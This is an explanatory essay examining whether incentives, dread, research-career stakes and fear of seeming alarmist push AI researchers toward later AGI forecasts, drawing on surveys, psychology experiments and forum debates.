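# Incentives that push AI forecasters toward longer timelines

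## What would it mean for an incentive to lengthen a forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, and the forecast dates vary with them. Governments, companies and funders use these forecasts to decide how soon to prepare, but nobody can check a forecast for 2040 until 2040 or until AGI arrives, so people also argue about the forecasters. They usually suspect those who predict AGI soon of having a reason to do so, but a researcher, an official or a professional critic can also gain something from predicting a distant date, or lose something by predicting a near one.

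An incentive here is a reward or penalty that depends on what a forecaster says or believes, not on whether it is true. A grant that goes only to people who expect AGI within ten years is an incentive toward shorter timelines, while ridicule from department colleagues for holding that view is an incentive toward longer ones.

### Dates, medians and definitions

A good timeline gives a probability for each year, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The usual one-number summary is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance has reached 50%.

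In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists when AGI would arrive. It also asked superforecasters, people whom the company Good Judgment picks for their strong record in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments are largely geopolitical, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so the record is not one of predicting AI. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such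 a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and this condition is easy to forget. Multiplying by the 0.8 probability that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is somewhere in the late 2050s. This is rough, since the medians of many people's answers do not multiply exactly as one person's would. Someone with these beliefs could therefore report 2050 or a date several years later, depending on whether they keep the condition.

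The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The survey's median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review also distinguishes between when an ability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it visibly affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A forecaster who wants to sound cautious can therefore give a later date, without saying anything false, by forecasting a more demanding milestone.

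### What counts as long in late 2026

"Short" and "long" timelines have no fixed length in years. In 2019, one participant in an online debate about timelines took the common refrain "timelines are short" to mean something between 5 and 25 years away, which would be 2024 to 2044.

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast that interviews many AI researchers, expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could plausibly come in 2027. Until recently, Patel had been among those with longer timelines. Show notes from the Limitless Podcast record an earlier estimate of a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year superintelligence had still seemed "at least the better part of a decade" away. The main reasons for the change were the speed with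 which AI had moved from school competitions to famous open problems in mathematics, and evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. That evidence included an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was running at twice the previous year's rate. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) recalls having argued for a year and a half that models' lack of basic learning abilities holds back their productivity. The new forecast went against that public position, so it is unlikely to have come from a habit of saying "soon".

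At the other end, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He and Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, disagree mostly about the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI research so fast, on a roughly fixed stock of computing power, that ten years of progress might happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for it is insufficient and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil therefore sees a serious chance of upheaval before 2030 even though his median is 2040, and anyone who hears only the median will miss that.

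Other forecasters' timelines are closer to Kokotajlo's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo himself, expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose its human researchers than the AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Compared with these forecasts, Erdil's 2040 is a long timeline, though people would have called it short in 2019. By late 2026, "short" usually means AI beyond the best human experts by about 2030, and a median of 2040 or later counts as long.

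### Four routes to a late date

Suppose a researcher tells a newspaper that AGI will come around 2045. The simplest explanation is that the researcher honestly believes it after weighing the evidence evenly. Erdil's forecast comes with a stated reason that a critic can dispute.

Motivated reasoning looks the same from outside. It means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Weighing the evidence evenly might have led our researcher to 2035. But the researcher finds 2035 unpleasant to think about, so they check every argument for it twice, accept the arguments for delay after checking them once, and end up sincerely believing 2042. Shading means reporting a different date from the one the forecaster privately believes. The researcher believes 2042 but tells the newspaper 2045, because 2045 will cause less trouble at work.

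Let *h* be the date an even weighing would give, *b* the date the forecaster believes and *r* the date the forecaster reports. Motivated reasoning is the gap *b* − *h*, which is seven years in the example, and shading is *r* − *b*, which is three. The public sees only *r*. An anonymous survey or a private bet may reveal *b*, which would make shading detectable. Nobody can observe *h*, because people disagree about what an even weighing would look like, so motivated reasoning is much harder to demonstrate than to allege.

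A selection effect is a slant in a group's views that comes from who joined or who answered, so it can occur without anyone changing what they think or say. Suppose five forecasters say 2030 and five say 2050, for an average of 2040. If four of the forecasters who say 2030 skip the survey, the average of those who remain is about 2047. Real surveys lean in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters also gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this profile fairly common in the AI safety community. These respondents expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than Grace's much broader sample, whose median was 2047. Some of that gap may come from when each survey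 ran, but a good part must come from who answered.

Published arguments can also skew toward longer timelines because people who expect AGI soon keep their reasons private. In the 2019 debate, one participant imagined someone who expects AGI soon because two techniques fit together. Saying so in public might prompt someone else to combine them, so the person has a reason to keep quiet. Another participant answered that such a person could still publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were holding back. That would be a good habit, though readers would have to trust a number whose basis they could not inspect.

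Shading and silence can also reinforce each other. If many people in a field privately expect AGI soon but give later dates in public, each sees only the others' public dates and wrongly concludes that few colleagues agree. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Fear of contradicting the apparent consensus can then lead each forecaster to keep shading or stay silent.

One partial remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probability forecasts under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. A common version sets the penalty as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of AGI by a given year and says 30% expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Saying 10% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. The difference,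 0.04, is the square of the misstatement. The rule therefore discourages deliberate misstatement by forecasters who care about their score. It helps less against motivated reasoning, because a person who has sincerely talked themselves into 10% will report 10% and expect to score well, and it does not affect who takes part.

An incentive can lengthen a forecast in any of these ways without making the new date wrong. A forecaster who moves a date from 2042 to 2045 because of an incentive may end up closer by accident, and an honest forecaster may still be badly wrong.

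### The familiar charge and its mirror image

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of the charge that incentives push AI forecasts toward early dates, and called it a "scam". Taylor argued that leaders of large projects have to persuade funders, and that an AI project is worth more if AGI is near, so the need for funding pushes estimates toward early dates. Taylor's main example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Near dates also make the work seem important. If a rival is about to build AGI, people who promise to build it first, and safely, can claim both resources and moral licence. On Taylor's account, the field also punishes people who argue in public that AI progress is overstated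 or that AGI is far off. Taylor's historical example was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom AI researchers shunned after a critique in 1965. None of this requires anyone to lie knowingly, and Taylor thought that such pressures often work because people are unaware of them.

The Human Brain Project is decent evidence that a bold promise can raise a lot of money. It is weaker evidence about forecasters who have no project to sell, or about how far their dates would move. Scott Alexander, a blogger, objected that one could make a similar case for bias in nearly any direction, and Taylor disputed this.

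Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a reply to Taylor that people working on AI could have "similarly compelling socio-political and subconscious reasons" to be biased against short timelines, and gave three pressures as examples.

One of Kulveit's three pressures is fear of regulation. An engineer who says AGI is five years away invites public and government attention to their work, and a distant date gives less cause for it. This pressure depends on an audience, so it should mainly produce shading. Another is reluctance to think about responsibility. People who believe their own field will soon produce AGI have to ask what it will do to people and whether to keep building it, and believing in a distant date lets them avoid those questions. This pressure needs no audience and could shift a belief that the person never tells anyone, which makes it a candidate for motivated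 reasoning, and an anonymous survey would not remove it. The last is fear of being taken for a doomsayer, which invites shading or silence and is the most likely of the three to produce pluralistic ignorance. Victoria Krakovna and Paul Christiano made related remarks about academic opinion in the same discussion.

Kulveit agreed that motivated reasoning was a serious concern, and concluded that it was unclear how the incentives add up. Kulveit also argued that a researcher can call AGI unrealistic or very far away while saying that narrow AI, the kind built for particular tasks, will have profound practical uses. That position brings most of the benefits that Taylor's funding argument attributed to short timelines, because the work still sounds important and worth funding. It also spares the researcher from having to think about AGI. If Kulveit is right, a need for funding does not by itself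 favour early AGI dates, and for some people the most comfortable position is to be very excited about AI while predicting a late date for AGI. Kulveit called these views purely personal and offered no measurements, so the reply shows that pressures toward late dates are plausible, but not how large they are.

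## Do dread and the wish for more time lengthen safety researchers' forecasts?

The reluctance to think about responsibility that Kulveit described applies most obviously to people who build AI. Safety researchers have a more direct reason to want AGI to arrive later, because many of them see a serious chance that it will lead to human extinction. If AGI comes in 2045 instead of 2030, they and their families get fifteen more years of ordinary life, and the field gets fifteen more years to work on the problem.

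### How dread could move a date

Dread would lengthen a forecast through motivated reasoning. A frightened researcher would check the arguments for an early date more closely than the arguments for a later one. The field has so few settled facts that anyone who looks hard for a flaw can usually find one.

Economists have a model of this kind of bias. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the fact that people who care about the future feel better or worse today because of what they expect. Optimism is therefore pleasant now, but it leads to worse decisions later, because a person can't believe one thing and plan by another. In the model, people end up with the beliefs that maximise their average well-being over time:

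W = E[(1/T) Σ Ê(U)]

Here U is the utility of the person's whole life and T is the number of periods in it. Ê is the expectation under the person's own beliefs, so Ê(U) is how good life looks to them in a given period, and Σ sums this over all periods. E is the expectation under the true probabilities, so it includes the damage from decisions based on false beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that picks beliefs as hard-wired rather than conscious, and the person doesn't know that their beliefs may be biased.

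As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose an even weighing of the evidence gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and let *q* be the chance that the researcher believes. Dread does them 2*q* of harm, in arbitrary units. Planning by the wrong probability does 10(0.5 − *q*)² of harm, which is tiny for small errors and grows quickly for large ones.

| Believed chance of AGI within ten years | Dread | Cost of worse plans | Total |
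|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 49% | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.981 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Lowering the estimated chance of AGI within ten years from 50% to 49% reduces dread by 0.02 and adds only 0.001 in harm from worse plans, so a little self-deception nearly always lowers the total of the two. That total is lowest at 40%, and by 30% the harm from worse plans cancels out all the reduction in dread. If the yearly chance of AGI stays constant until it arrives, a 50% chance within ten years puts the median ten years away and a 40% chance puts it about 13.6 years away, so dread lengthens the forecast by about three and a half years.

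If bad plans do twice as much harm, the best belief is 45% and the shift is half as large. The model therefore implies that people who base important decisions on a forecast should be less biased than people who merely have an opinion. That would include safety researchers, who choose projects, and sometimes whole careers, according to when they expect AGI.

However, dread need not affect the forecast date. Researchers fear a catastrophe soon, and the chance of that depends on both when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. Someone who sees a 40% chance of AGI within ten years, and a 50% chance that it would be catastrophic, would put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. They could halve that estimate by deciding that AGI is further off, or by deciding that making it safe is easier than they thought. Even a researcher very prone to wishful thinking could therefore have an unbiased timeline, if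 the wishful thinking affected only their estimate of the danger.

### Research that needs a late date

A doctorate takes about five years, and a theoretical programme on the foundations of safe AI might need fifteen before anyone can use the results. If AGI comes first, much of that work loses its value. A researcher who has worked on such a programme for ten years and built a reputation on it has a reason to find arguments for early AGI unconvincing, even if they feel no dread.

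The pressure isn't equally strong for everyone. Suppose a theoretical programme is worth 10 units if AGI arrives after 2041 and nothing otherwise, while a quick practical project is worth 2 units either way. The programme is the better choice if the chance of AGI after 2041 is above 20%. A researcher who puts that chance at 30% can openly expect AGI well before 2041 and still sensibly choose the theory, without any self-deception, because its expected value is 3 units.

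A researcher whose honest estimate is 15% ought to switch, since the theory is then worth only 1.5. If their estimate drifted up to 25%, they would feel justified in continuing, and they would lose only half a unit by doing so. The temptation is therefore greatest for people close to the point where they should switch projects, and it affects their estimate of the chance of a late date more than their median.

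The wish to do useful work can also shorten researchers' forecasts, depending on their research agenda. Work that depends on the details of today's language models will matter most if AGI arrives soon and resembles them. A researcher who has specialised in those models would lose out if AGI arrived in 2050 by a very different method.

### Experiments with shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are worse at recognising evidence that something bad may happen to them. In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in the direction linked to a threat, the participant had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shock, and they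 could win up to €20 for accuracy, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting what they saw. The experimenters also kept changing which direction was linked to the threat, so a habit of answering "left" could not produce the result.

Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6% of the time when it threatened a shock. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a possible loss of money and found gaps of roughly 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all four experiments, with 1,114 participants, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the researchers described the same payments either as losses or as gains. The gap was about 14 points for losses, while gains produced a small effect in the opposite direction. This suggests that fear distorts judgement more than hope does, which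 would make safety researchers' situation fairly conducive to wishful thinking.

The bias also grew when the evidence was harder to read. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. Evidence about the date of AGI is far more ambiguous than any tilted pattern, so in this respect the laboratory results may understate the problem.

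Engelmann and colleagues raised the monetary reward for a correct answer by up to 200 times. In the first three experiments, this did not reduce wishful thinking, although participants took longer and reported concentrating harder. In the fourth, effort could improve accuracy more directly, because participants had to say whether there were more blue or red dots and had time to count them. Higher rewards reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias.

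These results fit poorly with the belief-choice model, in which higher stakes reduce bias directly. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that higher stakes help only when they lead people to gather clearer evidence. Safety researchers can track computing power and test results, but no evidence in AI forecasting is as decisive as a count of dots. Having a career at stake may therefore reduce researchers' bias less than the model suggests.

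Two features of the experiments make it hard to estimate the size of the effect on AI forecasts. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking, so nobody can extrapolate from a small loss to human extinction. The participants also made snap judgements about a threat that passed in seconds, whereas a researcher may think about a timeline for months and discuss it with people who disagree.

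Safety researchers may also be less prone to this bias than the average person, or at least more used to the fear, because they chose to spend their careers on a frightening subject. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that a similar kind of self-selection could explain the smaller effect in their first experiment. The advertisement for it mentioned shocks, so it may have attracted people who were relatively comfortable with them.

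### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

The wish for more research time is closer to an ordinary preference than to fear, and psychologists have studied for decades whether people expect what they want. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed experiments that varied how much participants wanted an outcome they could not control. Participants usually know what share of the cards in a deck are marked. They win something if they draw a marked card in one round and lose something if they draw one in another.

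When experimenters asked participants to say which card they would draw, the odds of predicting a desirable outcome were 2.26 times the odds of predicting an undesirable one, across 12 samples and 841 people. When experimenters asked how likely the outcome was, the bias toward desirable outcomes practically disappeared. The standardised difference was 0.01 across nine samples and 286 people, where 0.2 counts as small. *People express more bias in their predictions than in their likelihood judgments* (2023) extends this contrast with newer experiments and attributes it partly to the different connotations of the two questions.

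This is a good reason to ask forecasters for probabilities. "When will AGI arrive?" calls for a single answer, like "Which card will you draw?", and hope can influence that answer more than it can influence an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035.

But the card players could answer 50% if they knew that half the cards were marked, whereas AI forecasters have no known probability to report. Krizan and Windschitl found only a handful of experiments on more realistic events, such as contests between teams, where participants had to work out the probability for themselves. In the five with usable data, covering 409 people, the average difference was 0.20, and the results varied widely. One experiment with trivia contests found people too optimistic about their teammates on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their wishful thinking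 when they expect someone to check the answer, and a forecaster who names 2040 will not face that check for many years.

The figure of 0.20 is therefore the most relevant to AI timelines, although the match is loose. If the medians in a group of researchers had a standard deviation of ten years, a bias of 0.20 standard deviations would add two years. That would matter to someone planning a doctorate, but it would explain little of the gap between people who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2050.

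The review left out outcomes that participants could influence, because wanting such an outcome can be a fair reason to expect it. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder. A researcher who campaigns to slow AI development may reasonably forecast a somewhat later date if the campaign has a real chance of success. An observer could easily mistake that forecast for wishful thinking.

Opinion surveys can mislead in a similar way. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl point out that such figures do not show that wishes shaped beliefs, since people may come to favour the candidate they expect to win. Similarly, if a survey found that researchers on slow theoretical programmes had later timelines, this might be because people who already expected late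 AGI chose slow programmes. A much better test would follow the same researchers over several years as they take up and drop projects.

### Looking away from the news

People can also protect a comfortable belief by not checking whether it is still true. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied how often investors logged in to their online accounts in 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined, even though logging in was free. Economists call this avoidance the ostrich effect. Investors who avoided their accounts after bad news in 2007 tended to do so again in 2008, so it seems to be a fairly stable trait.

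Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) found almost the reverse in *The Meerkat Effect*, which followed 617 British investors from 2004 to 2009. These investors logged in more after the market rose or fell, even at weekends, when they could not trade. The results may differ because Gherzi and colleagues selected active traders, whereas the investors in Sicherman and colleagues' data mostly held retirement savings.

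Researchers who test new AI systems probably resemble the active traders. The ostrich effect is more plausible in someone who works on an abstract problem and can go months without reading about the latest models. If they mostly skip reports of fast progress, they don't update their old forecast, and its date ends up too late. But both studies measured only attention, and neither shows that looking away made investors more optimistic.

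### Could distress make forecasts earlier?

Some people in the AI safety community suspect that emotion shortens forecasts instead. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay from about mid-2025 addressed to readers of the forum LessWrong, offers a psychological explanation for the community's focus on doom. It gives the hypothetical case of people who suffered distress in infancy, before they had words for it, and who can now express it only by describing the world as horrifying. When such people meet and agree about how bad things are, they feel heard but not comforted, so their descriptions get worse. The essay compares the result to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a sound seems to rise in pitch forever.

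If this is right, forecasters should keep predicting that AGI is near and keep moving the date later. The author proposed that if the situation in 2028 felt "basically like it does today", the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

The essay's main evidence is a personal experience. At a retreat in about 2015, the author was explaining how humanity ignores its real problems when a facilitator said that the author seemed upset and offered a hug. The author began to cry, and came to think that the ideas had been sensible but that distress was behind them. The episode shows how fear and argument can mix, but it doesn't involve a forecast date. The author was also unsure whether the theory was true, and admitted that it could be hard to disprove.

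The first forum user to reply objected that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few forecasts. The author had not known this. Another user replied that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence for longer timelines but would provide very little evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be. The second objection is a serious problem for the essay as a theory of timelines, because distress could inflate someone's estimate of the danger without changing their forecast of the date.

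The author suggested checking whether forecasts prove too early on average, as they should if distress affects them, but called this test slow and noisy. Recent history gives the idea little support. In 2026, for instance, Patel moved to earlier dates because of specific results in mathematics and AI research, which is hard to explain as alarm reinforcing itself.

Research on "bracing" gives a better reason to think fear could shorten forecasts. People often lower their expectations just before they receive news, perhaps to soften a disappointment. Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd describe a study in which students estimated their exam scores at four points, beginning a month beforehand. In such studies, optimism declines markedly as the result approaches.

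Expectations can also fall before public events. *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* reports a survey of Californians, conducted five times around a vote on legalising cannabis. As the vote approached, well-informed voters tended to become less confident that the measure would pass, though they may have been learning from the polls rather than bracing for bad news. The effect also has limits. *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* found no such decline over short periods in a task with repeated gambles.

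AGI has no scheduled arrival date, so a forecaster who expects it in 2050 has no reason to prepare for bad news soon. One who expects it in 2028 may feel that the news is close and prepare for the worst by expecting AGI even sooner. If so, fear would push early forecasts earlier and let late ones drift later. A survey average could then stay about the same while the individual forecasts moved further apart. This is speculative, but Engelmann and colleagues found a hint that both tendencies exist. Participants who described themselves as habitual pessimists showed somewhat less wishful thinking, although the pattern was clear only among those who had found the instructions easy to follow.

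Distress in general doesn't seem to turn people into pessimists. *Depressive realism*, a meta-analysis, compared the judgements of depressed and non-depressed people and found that both groups were too positive on average, with a standardised bias of 0.14 for depressed people and 0.29 for others. Depression differs from fear of AI, and the results depended partly on the methods. Still, they suggest that a gloomy safety researcher might just be less optimistic than their colleagues, and no more likely to expect AGI too early.

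### What safety researchers themselves report

No study appears to have measured whether dread or the wish for more research time changes safety researchers' timelines. First-person accounts are the closest substitute, and few separate these motives from others. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio has described his earlier resistance to arguments about AI risk.

One person who now works on AI safety recalled on a forum that in 2016 they gave about a 20% chance to AGI coming just from scaling up existing methods, yet their median forecast for AGI was later than 2035. They had expected the necessary computing power to take decades, and they also blamed social pressure from academic colleagues and a failure to think their beliefs through, but did not mention dread. They said that expecting more time had delayed their move to full-time safety work. This is the reverse of the research-time argument,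 which holds that a person's career influences their forecast.

Another forum user wrote that in the mid-2000s they expected superintelligence around 2035 to 2045. By 2018 they had moved to a later date because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and they returned to roughly the original range after OpenAI's GPT-3.5 appeared. They attributed both changes to evidence, but a person influenced by a motive they don't notice would do the same, so accounts like this can't rule out motivated reasoning.

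The pattern of opinion across the field is some evidence against a large effect. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI considered fairly typical of the safety community had much to dread, yet their dates were unusually early. Dread could still lengthen their forecasts, because people who expect dangerous AI soon are the most likely to join the field, and without dread their dates might have been even earlier. But any such effect has not been large enough to make their timelines long.

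A direct test would be fairly easy to run using the method in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*. Participants estimated the likelihood of 20 harmful effects of climate change, saw the scientific projection for each, and then estimated again. The researchers measured how much each participant's estimates changed relative to their initial error, and compared the changes after good news with those after bad. The study links optimistic updating to less environmentally friendly behaviour later.

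An experimenter could run an AI version by asking safety researchers when models will reach 20 specific abilities, showing them a well-founded forecast for each, and checking whether they revise their estimates more when the forecast is later than their own than when it is earlier. Critics of similar experiments have argued that rational updating can produce the same lopsided pattern, so the study would also need a comparison group with less to fear from early AGI.

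## Do academics give later dates to avoid seeming alarmist?

Dread can push a forecast later even if the forecaster never shares it. Academics also face social pressure, because colleagues, reviewers and hiring committees judge them partly by how sensible they sound. For much of AI's history, people who predicted human-level machines soon did not sound sensible, and the field had good reasons to be wary of them.

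### Lessons of the AI winters

Many of the researchers who founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956 predicted machines as intelligent as humans within a generation. Funders eventually noticed that the results fell short of such promises. In 1966 a committee advising the US government, known as ALPAC, reported very sceptically on machine translation, and the government drastically cut its funding for the work. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that no part of AI had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. The government then stopped funding AI research at most universities.

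Researchers call these slumps in money and interest AI winters. The name dates from 1984, when Roger Schank, who had worked through the 1970s slump, and others warned that enthusiasm had got out of control again. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press, leading to severe funding cuts and then the end of serious research.

In a field with that history, a bold forecast can harm other researchers. If one professor promises AGI in ten years and fails to deliver, funders may turn down the rest of the department too. A professor who predicts fifty years does much less damage to colleagues' grants if AGI arrives far sooner. So academics have a reason to frown on early dates, even from someone who isn't asking for money.

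Some academics give late dates because decades of forecasts have been too early. They are treating the track record as evidence, as an unbiased forecaster would. The incentive explains only any further shift toward later dates that comes from wanting to look like a serious scientist. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, because people talk about past hype in both cases.

### What researchers remember

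In the debate over Taylor's essay, Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019 and that they associated short ones with hype. Many of them, especially those who had lived through the AI winters, worried that the field would lose credibility and funding if the bubble burst, and they saw long timelines as "more scientifically respectable". Krakovna cited public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far off. Christiano likewise described short timelines as the less respectable view in academia. Taylor agreed that there was a pull toward mainstream opinion, including medium and long timelines, but saw it as one distortion among several.

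Another participant, who worked on practical uses of deep learning, thought that AI professionals were trying to manage the hype carefully. They expected the public to swing from seeing AI as a "wonderful panacea" to wanting to "burn it with fire", and feared that legitimate research would then lose its funding. Six years later, one participant admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and said the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people were underrating AI.

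Krakovna and Christiano both worked on AI safety, so they probably met more disapproval of early dates than a typical professor did. Their accounts are good evidence of what academics respected, but they don't establish that disapproval led anyone to give a later date, because a forecaster can know that a view is unfashionable and report it anyway.

The safety researcher who recalled that their median date for AGI in 2016 was later than 2035 comes closer to saying so. They remembered "a lot of social pressure from academic peers" against giving even a 20% chance to AGI from scaling alone, and against taking AGI seriously at all. They thought this pressure had probably made it harder to feel what their own beliefs implied, especially that AGI might come very soon.

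The researcher did not describe telling anyone a date they didn't believe, so this isn't shading. The pressure may not even have moved their median much. The 20% was the chance that scaling alone would be enough, not the chance of an early date, and they expected the necessary computing power to take decades, so it was compatible with a median after 2035. Any effect may have been to keep them from thinking through how soon AGI could come, which a survey that recorded only medians might have missed.

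The researcher's memory may also be unreliable. They were explaining an old forecast after short timelines had become much more common, and it is more comfortable to blame a mistake on pressure from colleagues than on poor judgement. However, they also blamed themselves for not having thought hard enough.

### A room filling with smoke

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a general explanation for this kind of reluctance in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His argument starts from an experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of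 the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

If each student in a group of three had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

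Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. He thought no result in AI would do the same for AGI, because people can always dispute what a result means. When a computer won at Go, for instance, anyone could say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

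Yudkowsky applied this to academics with a story from a conference. A panel of famous AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, while two of them stayed quiet. He asked the panel for the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50–60%. A few months later, a breakthrough raised the best score, though not to 80%. Yudkowsky concluded that when the panellists said AGI was decades away, they were saying something socially desirable to dampen hype and win applause, rather than forecasting.

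The panellists may have stayed silent for other reasons. The audience could check a two-year prediction and remember who had made it, so careful people had good reason to hesitate. A researcher might also be confident that AGI needs several unknown breakthroughs without knowing which tasks will turn out to be easy. The panellists do not seem to have worked out their long-range views in detail, but vague views could have led them to dates that were too early as well as too late.

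Yudkowsky also cited an earlier survey of 352 researchers by Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a median of 44 years, while those asked when every occupation would be fully automatable gave a median of 121 years. He attributed the gap to people producing numbers for something they could not estimate, guided by which answer seemed desirable. One reader pointed out that the second group had first given dates for a series of specific occupations, including one they expected to be especially hard to automate. Their date for all occupations then had to be at least as late as their date for that one. This order effect could explain a good part of the gap even without social pressure.

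Much of Yudkowsky's essay explains why honest experts could give dates that are too late. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told Orville it was fifty years away. Researchers at the frontier always find their work difficult, because they are paid to work on hard problems, and they may forget how much better their tools will be in five years. Most of them also don't know what the leading project has discovered. Experts could make all these mistakes in private, so a late date from an academic is weak evidence that they feared seeming alarmist, even if Yudkowsky is right that the date is too late.

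### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021) replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepted that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, but doubted that fear of looking afraid was the main reason. She also thought he had exaggerated how paralyzed people are.

Grace's first objection was that alarms don't reliably free people to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a real fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks alarms work mostly in other ways, such as waking people who are asleep or giving a cautious person evidence to cite besides their own fear. There is plenty of evidence about AI that people can cite in this way. It is less embarrassing to ask colleagues whether they have seen what the latest model can do than to tell them that AI seems frightening.

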